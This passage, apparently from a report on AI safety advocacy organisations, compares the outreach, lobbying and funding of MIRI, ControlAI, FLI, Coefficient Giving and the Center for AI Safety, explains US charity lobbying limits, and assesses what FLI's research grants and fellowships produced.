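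MIRI also changed its leadership when Malo Bourgon, who had been chief operating officer, became chief executive. In May, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI's communications aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide, and that MIRI believed nothing less would prevent a disaster. This aim is much narrower than Coefficient's. It also rules out much of ordinary lobbying, in which a group asks for a strong law and settles for a weaker one. In MIRI's view, a law that only made companies test their models more carefully would leave the main danger in place.

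One reader of MIRI's strategy announcement (2024) pointed out that MIRI had probably hired its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and that campaigning might need quite different people. MIRI responded by hiring such people and building a communications team and a technical governance team. The governance team studies how to control AI in practice, such as how countries might check that others were keeping to an agreement.

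In December 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team replied to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum about what MIRI was doing. The reply explained that MIRI had spent much of the year making the shift, and so had looked quieter from outside than in 2023. The team distinguished "rock content" (apparently large, lasting projects) from "wave content" (apparently quick responses to events), and had put more effort into rock content. MIRI still did some alignment research, though much less than before. It also did some work in Washington, but its 501(c)(3) status limited this.

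The largest outreach project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025. MIRI's CEO, Malo Bourgon, has also testified on AI risk to the Canadian Parliament.

MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, near the bottom of its range for the previous five years, so its campaigning replaced research instead of adding to it. FLI increased both its grants and its campaigning in 2025.

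MIRI did not need to persuade new donors before it changed course, because it still had money from large gifts in 2020 and 2021. It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019. A charity that depended on winning one research grant after another would have found the same decision much harder.

### ControlAI goes to legislators directly

ControlAI also wants to prevent superintelligence, and it spends much of its time talking to legislators one or two at a time. It says it began systematically briefing British lawmakers in November 2024. It relies mostly on contacting people with whom it has no previous connection.

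One of its policy advisers, García Martínez, has published unusually detailed accounts of the work. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) covers late 2024 to mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the people she briefed were members of the House of Commons, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and just under a third sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with only parliamentary staff. Two members of the team led most of the briefings. In a later post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports that she had doubled the number of meetings.

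ControlAI works this way because it wants to create "common knowledge" of the risks, meaning that each legislator knows about the danger and knows that others do too. A politician who privately worries about human extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but could find it easier to speak after learning that a hundred colleagues have put their names to the same worry.

ControlAI therefore asks the people it meets to sign a statement, and it publishes their names. *How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach*, an outside comparison with other British campaigns, counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, from more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the other legislatures. Supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who is now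 in the Lords, leads the campaign. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 125" supporters, so growth may have slowed.

For a small group with few connections, this is a good result from 160 meetings, but only about 46 of the 650 members of the Commons, or 7%, had signed. Legislators who agree to a meeting about AI risk are also more likely than their colleagues to be worried already, and signing a statement commits them to very little.

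ControlAI's other published totals are higher. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti claims that the organisation briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little over a year. ControlAI's page on its British work gives the number as "over 150", plus the Prime Minister's office. The larger number probably includes legislators in other countries, because the impact report also covers work in Canada. Outsiders can check the list of signatories but not the number of briefings.

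Miotti, who leads ControlAI, also credits it with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Claims like these are harder to judge, because AI was already a prominent subject and legislators might well have held some of the debates anyway. The hearings do show how closely some of these organisations work together, since the witnesses included Miotti, Bourgon from MIRI, and Tegmark and Aguirre from FLI.

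ControlAI uses public outreach to support its meetings with legislators. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter in Britain and the rest in the United States, and it gives them tools for writing to legislators and journalists. *How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach* puts the number of emails from British subscribers at over 10,000, or about one for every five of them. A legislator might hear about superintelligence from a few constituents and then from ControlAI's staff.

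The work has moved gradually from explaining a danger to asking for a law. By the American definitions, a briefing that ends with a request to sign a general statement is advocacy, since it concerns no particular bill. ControlAI has since drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes the bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them, but asking an MP to support one would clearly be lobbying.

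Unlike FLI, ControlAI doesn't have to choose between funding a study and funding a campaign, but it relies on other people's research for much of what it tells legislators.

### The five organisations compared

The budgets in the table are the latest available, but they cover different years and measure different things. Coefficient's figure is the money it expects to commit to others, some of which they will spend over several years. Most of the other figures are a single organisation's own spending or budget for one year. Even so, the differences in size are very large. Coefficient committed nearly 50 times as much to AI safety in August 2026 as the Center for AI Safety's charity had for all of 2024.

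| | FLI | Coefficient Giving | Center for AI Safety | MIRI | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Mostly grants to others | Grants to others | Own staff | Own staff, now less on alignment and more on governance | No funding programme |
| Public outreach | Own staff, advertising and grants | Grants to others | Mainly the charity | Own staff, a top priority since 2024 | Own staff and a mailing list |
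| Lobbying | Own staff and hired lobbyists | Mostly left to grantees | Mainly the Action Fund | Some policy work in Washington, within a charity's limits | Own staff, a main activity |
| Legal form | 501(c)(3), with related organisations | Several bodies, including an action fund | 501(c)(3) and a separate 501(c)(4) | 501(c)(3) | Nonprofit, exact form unclear |
| Main donor | Lightcone Foundation, with money from Buterin | Good Ventures, with money from Moskovitz and Tuna | Unclear | Large gifts from 2020 and 2021 | Unclear |
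| Latest budget | $46.2m spent in 2025 | Over $1,000m expected for AI safety in 2026 | Charity: about $7.2m in 2024. Action Fund: $0.14m in 2023 | $5.6m expected for 2024 | No figure |

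## How much lobbying may a charity do?

A US charity may lobby as long as lobbying stays a small part of its work. Congress wrote that limit into tax law in 1934 without putting a number on it. In 1976 it offered charities a second test, based on spending. Under that test, even the largest charity can spend only $1 million a year on lobbying before it owes a penalty tax.

### The vague test and the numerical one

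A 501(c)(3) that does not make the 501(h) election falls under the older "substantial part" test. The IRS looks at all the circumstances, including the money spent on lobbying and the time staff and volunteers gave to it. In 1955 a federal appeals court found that less than 5% of an organisation's time and effort was not substantial. In 1974 another court found that roughly 16% to 20% of a group's spending was substantial. No fixed percentage applies, so a charity between those figures can't be sure whether its lobbying is within the limit.

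A charity that misjudges the limit can lose its tax exemption after a single year of excessive lobbying, and it then owes tax on all its income. It also owes 5% of what it spent on lobbying that year, and managers who agreed to the spending knowing it would likely end the exemption can owe another 5%.

The alternative is the expenditure test under section 501(h). A charity opts in by filing Form 5768 at any time during the tax year, and the choice stands until the charity revokes it. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the yearly allowance:

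- 20% of the first $500,000 of exempt-purpose spending
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of everything above $1.5 million, until the whole allowance reaches $1 million

According to the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*, exempt-purpose spending includes everything a charity spends except investment management, unrelated businesses and certain fundraising costs. A charity may use its whole allowance for direct lobbying, but only a quarter of it for grassroots lobbying.

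The penalties are milder too. A charity that overspends pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it risks its exemption only if its lobbying over four years exceeds 150% of its combined allowances. In an example from the Treasury regulations, reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, a charity with allowances of $355,000 over four years spends $420,000 on lobbying. It owes $16,250 in tax for the three years in which it exceeded its allowance, but it keeps its exemption because its total is below the four-year ceiling of $532,500.

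The two tests also require different records. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that the substantial part test measures lobbying activity, so a charity must track unpaid work as well as spending. The expenditure test counts only spending. If an unpaid director takes the train to Washington to ask a senator to vote for a bill, the charity must count the fare but not the director's time.

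### What the limit comes to

The allowance grows more slowly than the charity does, and above $17 million it stops growing.

| Exempt-purpose spending | Calculation | Lobbying allowance | Share of spending | Grassroots limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5m | $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 | $225,000 | 15% | $56,250 |
| $17m | $225,000 + 5% of $15.5m | $1,000,000 | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $46.2m | The cap applies | $1,000,000 | 2.2% | $250,000 |

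The last row is what FLI spent in 2025. Without the cap, its allowance would have been about $2.46 million. Congress has never raised the cap, though US consumer prices have risen more than fivefold since 1976.

A very large charity might therefore be able to lobby more under the vague test. Five percent of FLI's 2025 spending would be $2.3 million, more than twice the cap. But the IRS has never accepted 5% as a safe level, and FLI could lose its exemption over a single year's lobbying.

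The scale also favours many small charities over one big one. A single charity that spends $45 million can put $1 million into lobbying, while 30 independent charities that spend $1.5 million each can put in $6.75 million between them. A big charity can't avoid the $1 million limit simply by splitting itself up, because charities that control one another's positions on legislation form an "affiliated group" and share one allowance. The IRS's *Schedule C (Form 990)* (2024), on which charities report lobbying, has a box for such groups. Independent grantees each keep their own allowance, which gives a funder like Coefficient Giving, which spreads its money across hundreds of grants, an advantage over a group that does most of its own policy work.

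### What the Future of Life Institute reports

FLI uses the expenditure test. Its 2024 tax return includes figures in the part of Schedule C reserved for charities that have filed Form 5768. Siviq republishes these figures, which cover four years.

| Year | Total spending | Reported lobbying | Allowance | Share of allowance used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $16.1m | $89,004 | $953,289 | 9% |
| 2022 | $379.0m | $293,683 | $1,000,000 | 29% |
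| 2023 | $16.3m | $377,752 | $965,886 | 39% |
| 2024 | $17.4m | $401,201 | $1,000,000 | 40% |

The legal limit did not constrain FLI's lobbying in these years. In 2024, FLI could have spent almost $600,000 more on lobbying without paying any tax. It reported only direct lobbying that year and gave no figure for grassroots lobbying.

FLI's grantmaking raises its lobbying allowance, because grants count as exempt-purpose spending. Without the $7.46 million in grants on its 2024 return, its allowance would have been about $647,000. The allowance stops growing once exempt-purpose spending reaches $17 million, so the much larger grants of 2025 did not raise it further.

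Reported lobbying made up 2.3% of FLI's spending in 2024. It was 8% of the $5.32 million that FLI's annual report lists for policy work, and 13% of the $3.05 million listed in its tax return, which puts more spending under education and grantmaking.

Much of a lobbying firm's work does not count as lobbying for tax purposes. FLI paid the law firm Dentons $439,130 in 2024 for "strategic and lobbying consulting", but reported only $277,827 in lobbying fees to all firms. Apparently more than a third of the Dentons bill was for other advice. FLI reported about $123,000 in other lobbying spending, which presumably covers staff time and expenses.

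### Advertisements, research, grants and foreign governments

FLI spent $1.86 million on marketing and communications in 2024, over seven times its limit on grassroots lobbying. It could still properly report no grassroots lobbying, because an advertisement that contains only a call to "regulate AI" doesn't address specific legislation.

A charity's message can be grassroots lobbying even if it doesn't name a bill. Under the Treasury regulations, a specific proposal can count as legislation before any legislator has introduced it, so "Tell Congress to require a licence for every large AI model" could be grassroots lobbying, while "regulate AI" is too vague. If a charity pays for a television advertisement in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised AI bill, and the advertisement urges viewers to contact Congress about AI, the IRS will presume that it is grassroots lobbying even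 if it doesn't mention the bill. The charity can respond that it regularly runs such advertisements regardless of what Congress is doing.

These distinctions matter a great deal to FLI, which spent $5.79 million on marketing and communications in 2025. If all of that had been grassroots lobbying, it would have been nearly four times the four-year ceiling of about $1.5 million. Political Law Briefing points out that the precise definitions come with the 501(h) election, so a charity under the substantial part test has less certainty.

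A charity may publish a study that supports or opposes a bill, and send it to legislators, without counting the cost as lobbying. The study must present the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions, go to more than one side of the debate, and not directly urge readers to contact legislators. Technical advice that a legislative committee requests in writing doesn't count as lobbying either. But if a charity prepares a report mainly for a grassroots campaign, the cost of the report can count as lobbying. An organisation that both funds studies and campaigns on them needs to watch for this more than one that only does research.

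Whether a grant counts as lobbying by the donor depends on who receives it and on what terms. FLI's $1.5 million in general support to IASEAI, another 501(c)(3), does not count as lobbying by FLI. If IASEAI spends some of it on lobbying, that spending counts against IASEAI's own limit. A grant that FLI earmarked for lobbying would count against FLI's limit.

Grants to a 501(c)(4), such as the $25,000 FLI gave the Future Coalition, are riskier. Such a grant normally counts as the giver's lobbying, up to the amount the recipient spends on lobbying. The giver can avoid this by restricting the money to a specific charitable project and requiring records that show it was spent on that project.

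Lobbying abroad counts as well, since the IRS treats foreign laws as legislation. If FLI staff ask a member of the European Parliament to vote for an amendment, FLI has to count the cost. A meeting with the European Commission generally doesn't count, because the Commission is an executive body. FLI's return lists $36,665 for lobbying in Europe in 2024, compared with $1.57 million for its European policy programme.

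Under US tax law, talks with diplomats at the United Nations are usually not lobbying either. The exception is talks about a treaty that would need the Senate's consent, because such a treaty counts as legislation once American representatives start to negotiate it. A charity can therefore argue for a treaty on autonomous weapons for years before its spending counts as lobbying.

### Stricter rules for private foundations

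A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) that typically gets its money from one person, family or company. It can't choose the expenditure test, and it has no lobbying allowance. It owes a 20% tax on whatever it spends on lobbying, and a further 100% if it fails to correct the mistake. Managers who knowingly approve the spending can owe tax themselves. These taxes amount to a ban, though foundations may still fund research and technical advice that don't count as lobbying.

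Foundations can nevertheless support charities that lobby. Good Ventures, the private foundation behind most of Coefficient's grants, may give general support to such a charity as long as the money isn't earmarked for lobbying. It may also fund a particular project up to the cost of the parts that aren't lobbying. If a $1 million project includes $200,000 of lobbying, a foundation can safely give up to $800,000, and someone else has to pay for the rest.

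The Future of Life Institute (FLI) receives 99% of its revenue from one related foundation but can still lobby, because it does not count as a private foundation itself. According to its 2025 accounts, it qualifies under section 509(a)(3), which covers charities that exist to support other charities. On its 2024 return, FLI named the Future of Life Foundation as the body it supports and counted all $17.4 million of its spending as support. The everyday relationship looks different, since FLI is much larger and better known than the Future of Life Foundation.

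### Why groups add a 501(c)(4)

A group that wants to lobby beyond these limits can set up a 501(c)(4), as the Center for AI Safety did, and use it to run as many advertisements asking people to call their senators as it can afford.

A 501(c)(4) can also do some election work, which a 501(c)(3) may not do at all, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains. The sums in election work are now large. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a 501(c)(4) with several political committees of its own.

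Some donors also value the privacy. The Congressional Research Service (2010) reported that exempt groups had to give the IRS the names of their large donors but generally didn't have to make them public. In 2020 the Treasury stopped requiring 501(c)(4)s to give the IRS those names, though they still have to keep them on file.

A separate 501(c)(4), however, needs its own board, bank account and donors. The charity can share staff and an office with it, but the 501(c)(4) has to pay its fair share of the expenses, because a subsidy from the charity could count as the charity's lobbying.

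FLI may already have a 501(c)(4) advocacy arm. Longterm Wiki describes Future of Life Action and Research, an organisation related to FLI, as that arm, but the site's own check could not verify the claim. At the end of 2025 Future of Life Action and Research owed FLI only $2,883 for shared costs, so FLI does not seem to have been paying many of that organisation's bills.

### Why one organisation reports different totals

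Tax law limits lobbying in the United States, but the public learns about it mainly through a separate law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Under the Act, lobbyists file quarterly reports on their contacts with Congress and senior federal officials, and they must list the bills and issues they worked on. The Act covers some meetings about regulations that the tax definition of lobbying leaves out. It doesn't cover lobbying of state legislatures or foreign parliaments, or appeals to the public.

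FLI's filings under this law total about $450,000 up to March 2026, according to Congress Wiki, which summarises disclosure data. The site doesn't give a start date and names only Dentons as FLI's lobbying firm. The total is well below the $1.16 million FLI reported to the IRS for 2021 to 2024, which also includes its own staff costs and its lobbying outside Washington.

FLI's lobbying disclosure filings show which bills it lobbied on, whereas Schedule C of its tax return gives only the amount it spent. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists the bills, which in 2021 and 2022 included several annual spending bills and the proposed United States Innovation and Competition Act.

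The European Union defines lobbying far more broadly than the United States does. Its Transparency Register covers efforts to influence EU policy through meetings, conferences, position papers, research, open letters and public campaigns. Much of FLI's work in Brussels would count, including work considered research or outreach in the United States.

Yet the register may not show what a nonprofit spends on lobbying. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) explains that organisations that describe themselves as non-commercial have not had to declare a lobbying budget since September 2021. The Future Society, another American charity that works on AI policy, declared no costs for 2023. It did declare four people working the equivalent of two full-time jobs, and its entry lists seven high-level meetings with the European Commission. For nonprofits, these staff and meeting figures are more useful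 than the budget entry.

Germany's Lobbyregister covers attempts to influence the federal parliament and government. FLI's entry, in the German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists zero euros in lobbying spending for 2025 and 0.00 full-time lobbying jobs. It also lists three people who lobby for FLI, including its president, Max Tegmark. The entry describes occasional events and direct meetings with politicians, and its one specific aim is for Germany to start negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons.

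FLI most likely did very little lobbying in Germany in 2025 and assigned no cost to it, though a budget of exactly zero is odd for an organization with three named lobbyists.

| Source | Period | FLI's reported lobbying | Main coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax return | 2024 | $401,201 | Specific legislation in any country, including staff costs |
| US lobbying disclosures | Up to March 2026, start unclear | About $450,000 | Contacts with Congress and senior federal officials |
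| EU Transparency Register | Yearly | No budget required | Most efforts to influence EU policy |
| German Lobbyregister | 2025 | €0 | Contacts with the federal parliament and government |

The sum of these figures would be meaningless, because they overlap and cover different periods. The German entry is more informative about FLI's donors than about its lobbying. It lists the Lightcone Foundation as the source of nearly all FLI's gifts for 2025, whereas the public copy of FLI's 2024 American return replaces every contributor's name with "restricted".

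## What has the research funding produced?

FLI's research grants have led to dozens of papers, and its fellowships have supported 19 young researchers. It's much harder to tell how much of this work would have happened without FLI. The most detailed assessment comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and covers FLI's first programme, in 2015, which Open Philanthropy partly paid for. Open Philanthropy thought the programme had helped the field grow, but wasn't sure by how much.

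### How FLI chose its first projects

In January 2015 FLI held an AI conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then promised FLI $10 million for such research, and FLI set aside about $6 million of it for a first round of grants.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out the rules for its grants in a public call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). Projects had to make AI safer or more useful to society, not more capable. FLI wanted work that was too speculative, long-term or uncommercial for the usual funders, such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It expected to spend about half of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. Education included short courses for journalists and policymakers, so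 the research programme could also fund some outreach.

Applicants first sent a short summary and a rough budget. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 applications requested about $100 million in total. Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals, most of them up to 15 pages long. Other experts then reviewed these confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them.

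In July FLI announced 37 winners, or about one applicant in eight. It planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years, although its archive now lists the total as $6.5 million. FLI sent the money through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

The grant winners had very different aims. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists three projects on how AI systems could learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Another team worked on AI systems that explain their decisions. Other grants funded studies of AI's economic effects and of human control over autonomous weapons, and a new centre for AI policy shared by Oxford and Cambridge. One team proposed a one-day summit in Washington to put AI and the future of work on the national agenda, according to the Future of Life Institute's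 *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

Some of the grants were very small. AI Impacts, a group that tries to forecast the development of AI, received $49,310. With $8,700 from another institute, that was enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016, plus a little for workshops and the group's website.

### Open Philanthropy's part

Before Open Philanthropy decided to contribute to the competition, one of its programme officers, Howie Lempel, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy concluded that $6 million would leave good projects unfunded, so it added $1,186,000.

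Open Philanthropy's grant also solved a practical problem. Musk's gift had to pay out $2 million in each of three years. If FLI gave part of the first year's money to a one-year project, the same amount would be left unassigned in the second and third years. Open Philanthropy's grant could pay for the shorter projects, and Lempel helped to spread some of the other budgets over three years.

Amodei also joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would otherwise have failed in the first round. Ten passed that round, and four won grants.

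Open Philanthropy was pleased with the winners but had some complaints about the process. FLI wanted Open Philanthropy's help in choosing projects as well as its money, so FLI had reason to be frank about the projects' weaknesses but also reason to praise them. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's estimate had implied.

FLI also told finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000. Open Philanthropy suspected that this advice had led some strong teams to withdraw, and that it partly explained why deep learning was less represented among the winners than it might have been. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, is the method behind today's chatbots, so in hindsight the programme may have lost some of its most relevant applicants to save fairly small sums.

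### What the first grants achieved

Papers are the easiest output to count. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. FLI's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018) lists another 33 academic papers for 2017. Yet in July 2018 FLI's co-founder Victoria Krakovna still put the total at "over 40" (quoted in Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). Krakovna may have used an old figure, or the 2017 count may include papers that had not been peer-reviewed.

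A count of papers doesn't show whether anyone used them. Citations are better evidence of use, but they take years to build up, and a paper can collect many because other researchers think it is wrong. For a programme meant to build the field, a funder could also reasonably check whether the people it paid stayed in it, though people who care about AI safety might have stayed without the funding.

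None of these measures shows what the grants changed. A professor who wins one may publish a paper that she would have written anyway with other funding. A funder can better estimate the effect of its grants by comparing the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out. If both groups went on to do similar safety research, the grants probably added little. FLI's panel ranked the full proposals, so FLI should have had the data for this comparison, but only a handful of projects would have been close to the cutoff.

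Open Philanthropy relied on judgement instead. About a year and a half after the projects began, its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) sorted most of them by how useful they seemed and whether they would have happened anyway.

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the programme |
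| 6 on policy and strategy | At least some were somewhat likely to have happened anyway |
| 8 by people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| 2 for the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | Likely to be valuable, and Open Philanthropy later funded both |

If these groups don't overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 projects. Open Philanthropy explicitly judged only nine, about a quarter of the programme, to be both promising and unlikely to have gone ahead otherwise. It didn't say whether the four best projects for the field would have happened anyway.

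These are rough opinions. Daniel Dewey, who made many of the judgements, had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in his ratings. He had also helped FLI run the programme before he joined Open Philanthropy, and FLI's staff reviewed the assessment before publication. The assessment still contains enough criticism to be useful.

Open Philanthropy thought that about eight projects would have gone unfunded without its grant, although FLI might have supported some of them by cutting other projects' budgets. After a year, six were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the results were worth the money, but was less sure they were worth the time he had spent.

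Open Philanthropy also became more worried about researchers relabeling their existing work as safety research. Someone studying how robots plan their movements, for example, could add a paragraph about safety to a proposal and carry on as before. The small size of the grants may also have limited what researchers could do. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student.

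### Did the grants make the subject respectable?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed in its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* that the field had expanded after FLI's first round of grants. Open Philanthropy believed that the programme had made AI safety research seem more legitimate, though it couldn't tell how much.

The grantees included Tom Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the main professional bodies for AI researchers, and Francesca Rossi, who headed the organisation behind a leading international AI conference. A workshop the programme supported at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning presented AI safety to a mainstream academic audience.

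The programme may have influenced government funders too. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the grantees, pressed the NSF to use wording similar to FLI's in one of its calls for research. Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF official had contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, but it didn't know whether the grants had played any part. DARPA also started a programme on explainable AI, though Open Philanthropy had no specific evidence that FLI's grants had led to it.

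The order of events also makes it hard to give the grants most of the credit. The founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter before Musk promised any money, and he gave their support as his reason for donating. Dietterich and Rossi were already eminent, so the programme's reputation probably benefited from their involvement as much as their own did. AI was also improving quickly, which would have drawn some researchers to the subject even without grants.

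The grants probably helped, but the subject already had some respectable supporters. Money may have mattered more to junior researchers, such as graduate students, who need funding to take up an unusual subject, than to famous professors, who can do so with little risk. Surveys of AI researchers from before and after 2015 would test the claim better than a list of well-known grantees.

### Support with reservations

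Open Philanthropy was less impressed by FLI's plans outside AI research. In March 2016 it gave FLI $100,000 in general support and published its doubts in *Future of Life Institute — General Support*.

FLI planned to spend about $150,000 on a small news operation covering catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy thought press coverage of AI risk was often poor, but doubted that FLI's articles would improve it much. FLI also wanted to persuade universities, cities and other investors to stop investing in companies that made nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy thought this campaign was unlikely to change much, because a university's investments probably had little effect on what governments did with their weapons.

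In its 2016 annual report, FLI claims $1 billion in commitments to nuclear divestment. That would answer one of Open Philanthropy's questions, whether any investors would be interested, but not the objection about government policy.

Open Philanthropy gave the money anyway because it admired FLI's earlier work and wanted to learn what FLI could do on other subjects. It gave general support again in 2018, 2019 and 2020. One grant of $100,000 was mainly for running another call for technical research, the kind of work Open Philanthropy had praised earlier.

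### From projects to fellowships

FLI spent another $2 million of Musk's money on ten grants in 2018. According to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams applied and asked for $47 million. The call focused on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person can. It was narrower than the earlier call, which drew about 300 teams, so the drop doesn't show that interest had fallen. The two largest grants, $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe's programme on AI governance and to Marcus Hutter's theoretical work on controlling a very general AI system.

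Vitalik Buterin's gift let FLI plan on a larger scale. *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced a multi-year, $25 million programme to reduce existential risk. Its first awards were fellowships for people working on AI safety. Almost 100 people applied, and a panel of 25 academics chose nine (Jones, 2022, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*). Later groups of fellows were much smaller.

| Starting year | PhD fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
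|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 4 |

According to *Technical PhD Fellowships*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a doctoral fellow in the United States, Britain or Canada gets five years of tuition and fees, a $10,000 research fund and $40,000 a year to live on. The living allowance alone comes to $200,000 over five years. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* lists a total of about $1.84 million for eleven doctoral students, or about $167,000 each. FLI's postdoctoral fellows get $80,000 a year.

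Six of the 15 doctoral fellows went to the University of California, Berkeley. Stanford and Cambridge had two each, and Oxford, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and ETH Zurich had one each. For the remaining fellow, Zhijing Jin, FLI lists only a current job, as an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. It doesn't list later jobs for the other 14.

Under an unusual FLI rule, new fellows must agree to give half of their pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that is racing to build AGI and isn't pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. The donation would include half of any bonus or stock options and go to a charity that the fellow and FLI both accept.

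FLI considers a job on a leading company's safety team a net harm to humanity, though many funders would count it as a success. The rule may keep some researchers independent, but it may also put off good applicants who want to study the most powerful AI systems at the companies that build them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits its fellows with "a deep and lasting impact", but it has published little evidence for this. Its page for the doctoral programme lists 15 papers, 11 of them from Jin's laboratory. One of the other four, by a group including three fellows, surveys problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots using people's ratings of their answers. Ten of the doctoral fellows have no papers listed under their names. The page for the other programme, the Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships, reads "No results to show yet", four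 years after the first award. Poor record-keeping is a more likely explanation than a lack of research, but it leaves donors with little evidence for judging the programmes.

The list also shows how hard it is to keep a research programme on topic. FLI's definition of existential safety research excludes work on lesser harms unless it is part of a coherent plan for preventing existential ones. Several papers from Jin's laboratory deal with political bias or online content moderation. They may well be part of such a plan, but that isn't clear from their titles alone.

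FLI is now reassessing the fellowships. A useful review would trace all 19 fellows and compare their careers with those of shortlisted applicants who didn't win.

### Two small competitions in 2024

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also used research grants to examine the common argument that powerful AI should be built quickly because it will end poverty, cure disease and solve climate change. It asked for papers on how AI might affect the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals in these areas. More than 100 people or teams applied, most of them from poorer countries. FLI gave ten of them $15,000 each, a total of $150,000, which was less than 1% of its spending that year. The winners studied subjects such as the labour market, deaths in childbirth and teaching about climate change.

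In a second call, FLI asked for designs for global institutions to govern advanced AI, and chose six proposals from Europe, the United States and South America. One was for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together, and another was for a global agency to deal with AGI.

Most of the papers from both calls are now on FLI's website. A funder can reasonably expect a careful paper for $15,000, but not years of fieldwork. The designs for institutions should be judged differently from technical research, because even a very good design has little effect unless a government adopts it.

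### How the sums compare today

FLI was a major funder of AI safety research in 2015. Its first funding round, spread over three years, came to about $2.3 million a year, about a quarter of the Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate for the whole field in 2017.

By 2025, Coefficient's grants for technical safety research totaled more than 22 times that entire round. Its November 2025 grant to Redwood Research alone was about five times the size of the round.

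Companies and governments also fund safety research. Nvidia has promised computing time worth about $50 million a year, and AI companies pay for their own safety teams. FLI therefore funds an even smaller share of all safety research than the comparison with Coefficient suggests.

Another $7 million spread over 37 projects would now add little to the field's total funding. It could still help particular kinds of work if FLI chose projects that Coefficient, the companies and governments wouldn't pay for, as it set out to do in 2015.

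## What does public outreach change?

Public outreach has made it easier for experts and politicians to say that AI could be catastrophic. It hasn't stopped anyone from building more powerful AI, although two of the three best-known public statements demanded a halt. Experiments suggest that headlines about extinction raise people's concern a little, but that messages about jobs and children appeal to them more. FLI's advertising has shifted toward those topics. The effect of campaigns on public opinion is much harder to measure, because chatbots, job fears and accidents have been changing it too.

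### What each method is for

An open letter works mainly through its signatures. When hundreds of respected people sign, other experts find it less embarrassing to admit that they fear AI. The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives roughly this reason for publishing it. ControlAI hopes its list of supporters will have the same effect on legislators.

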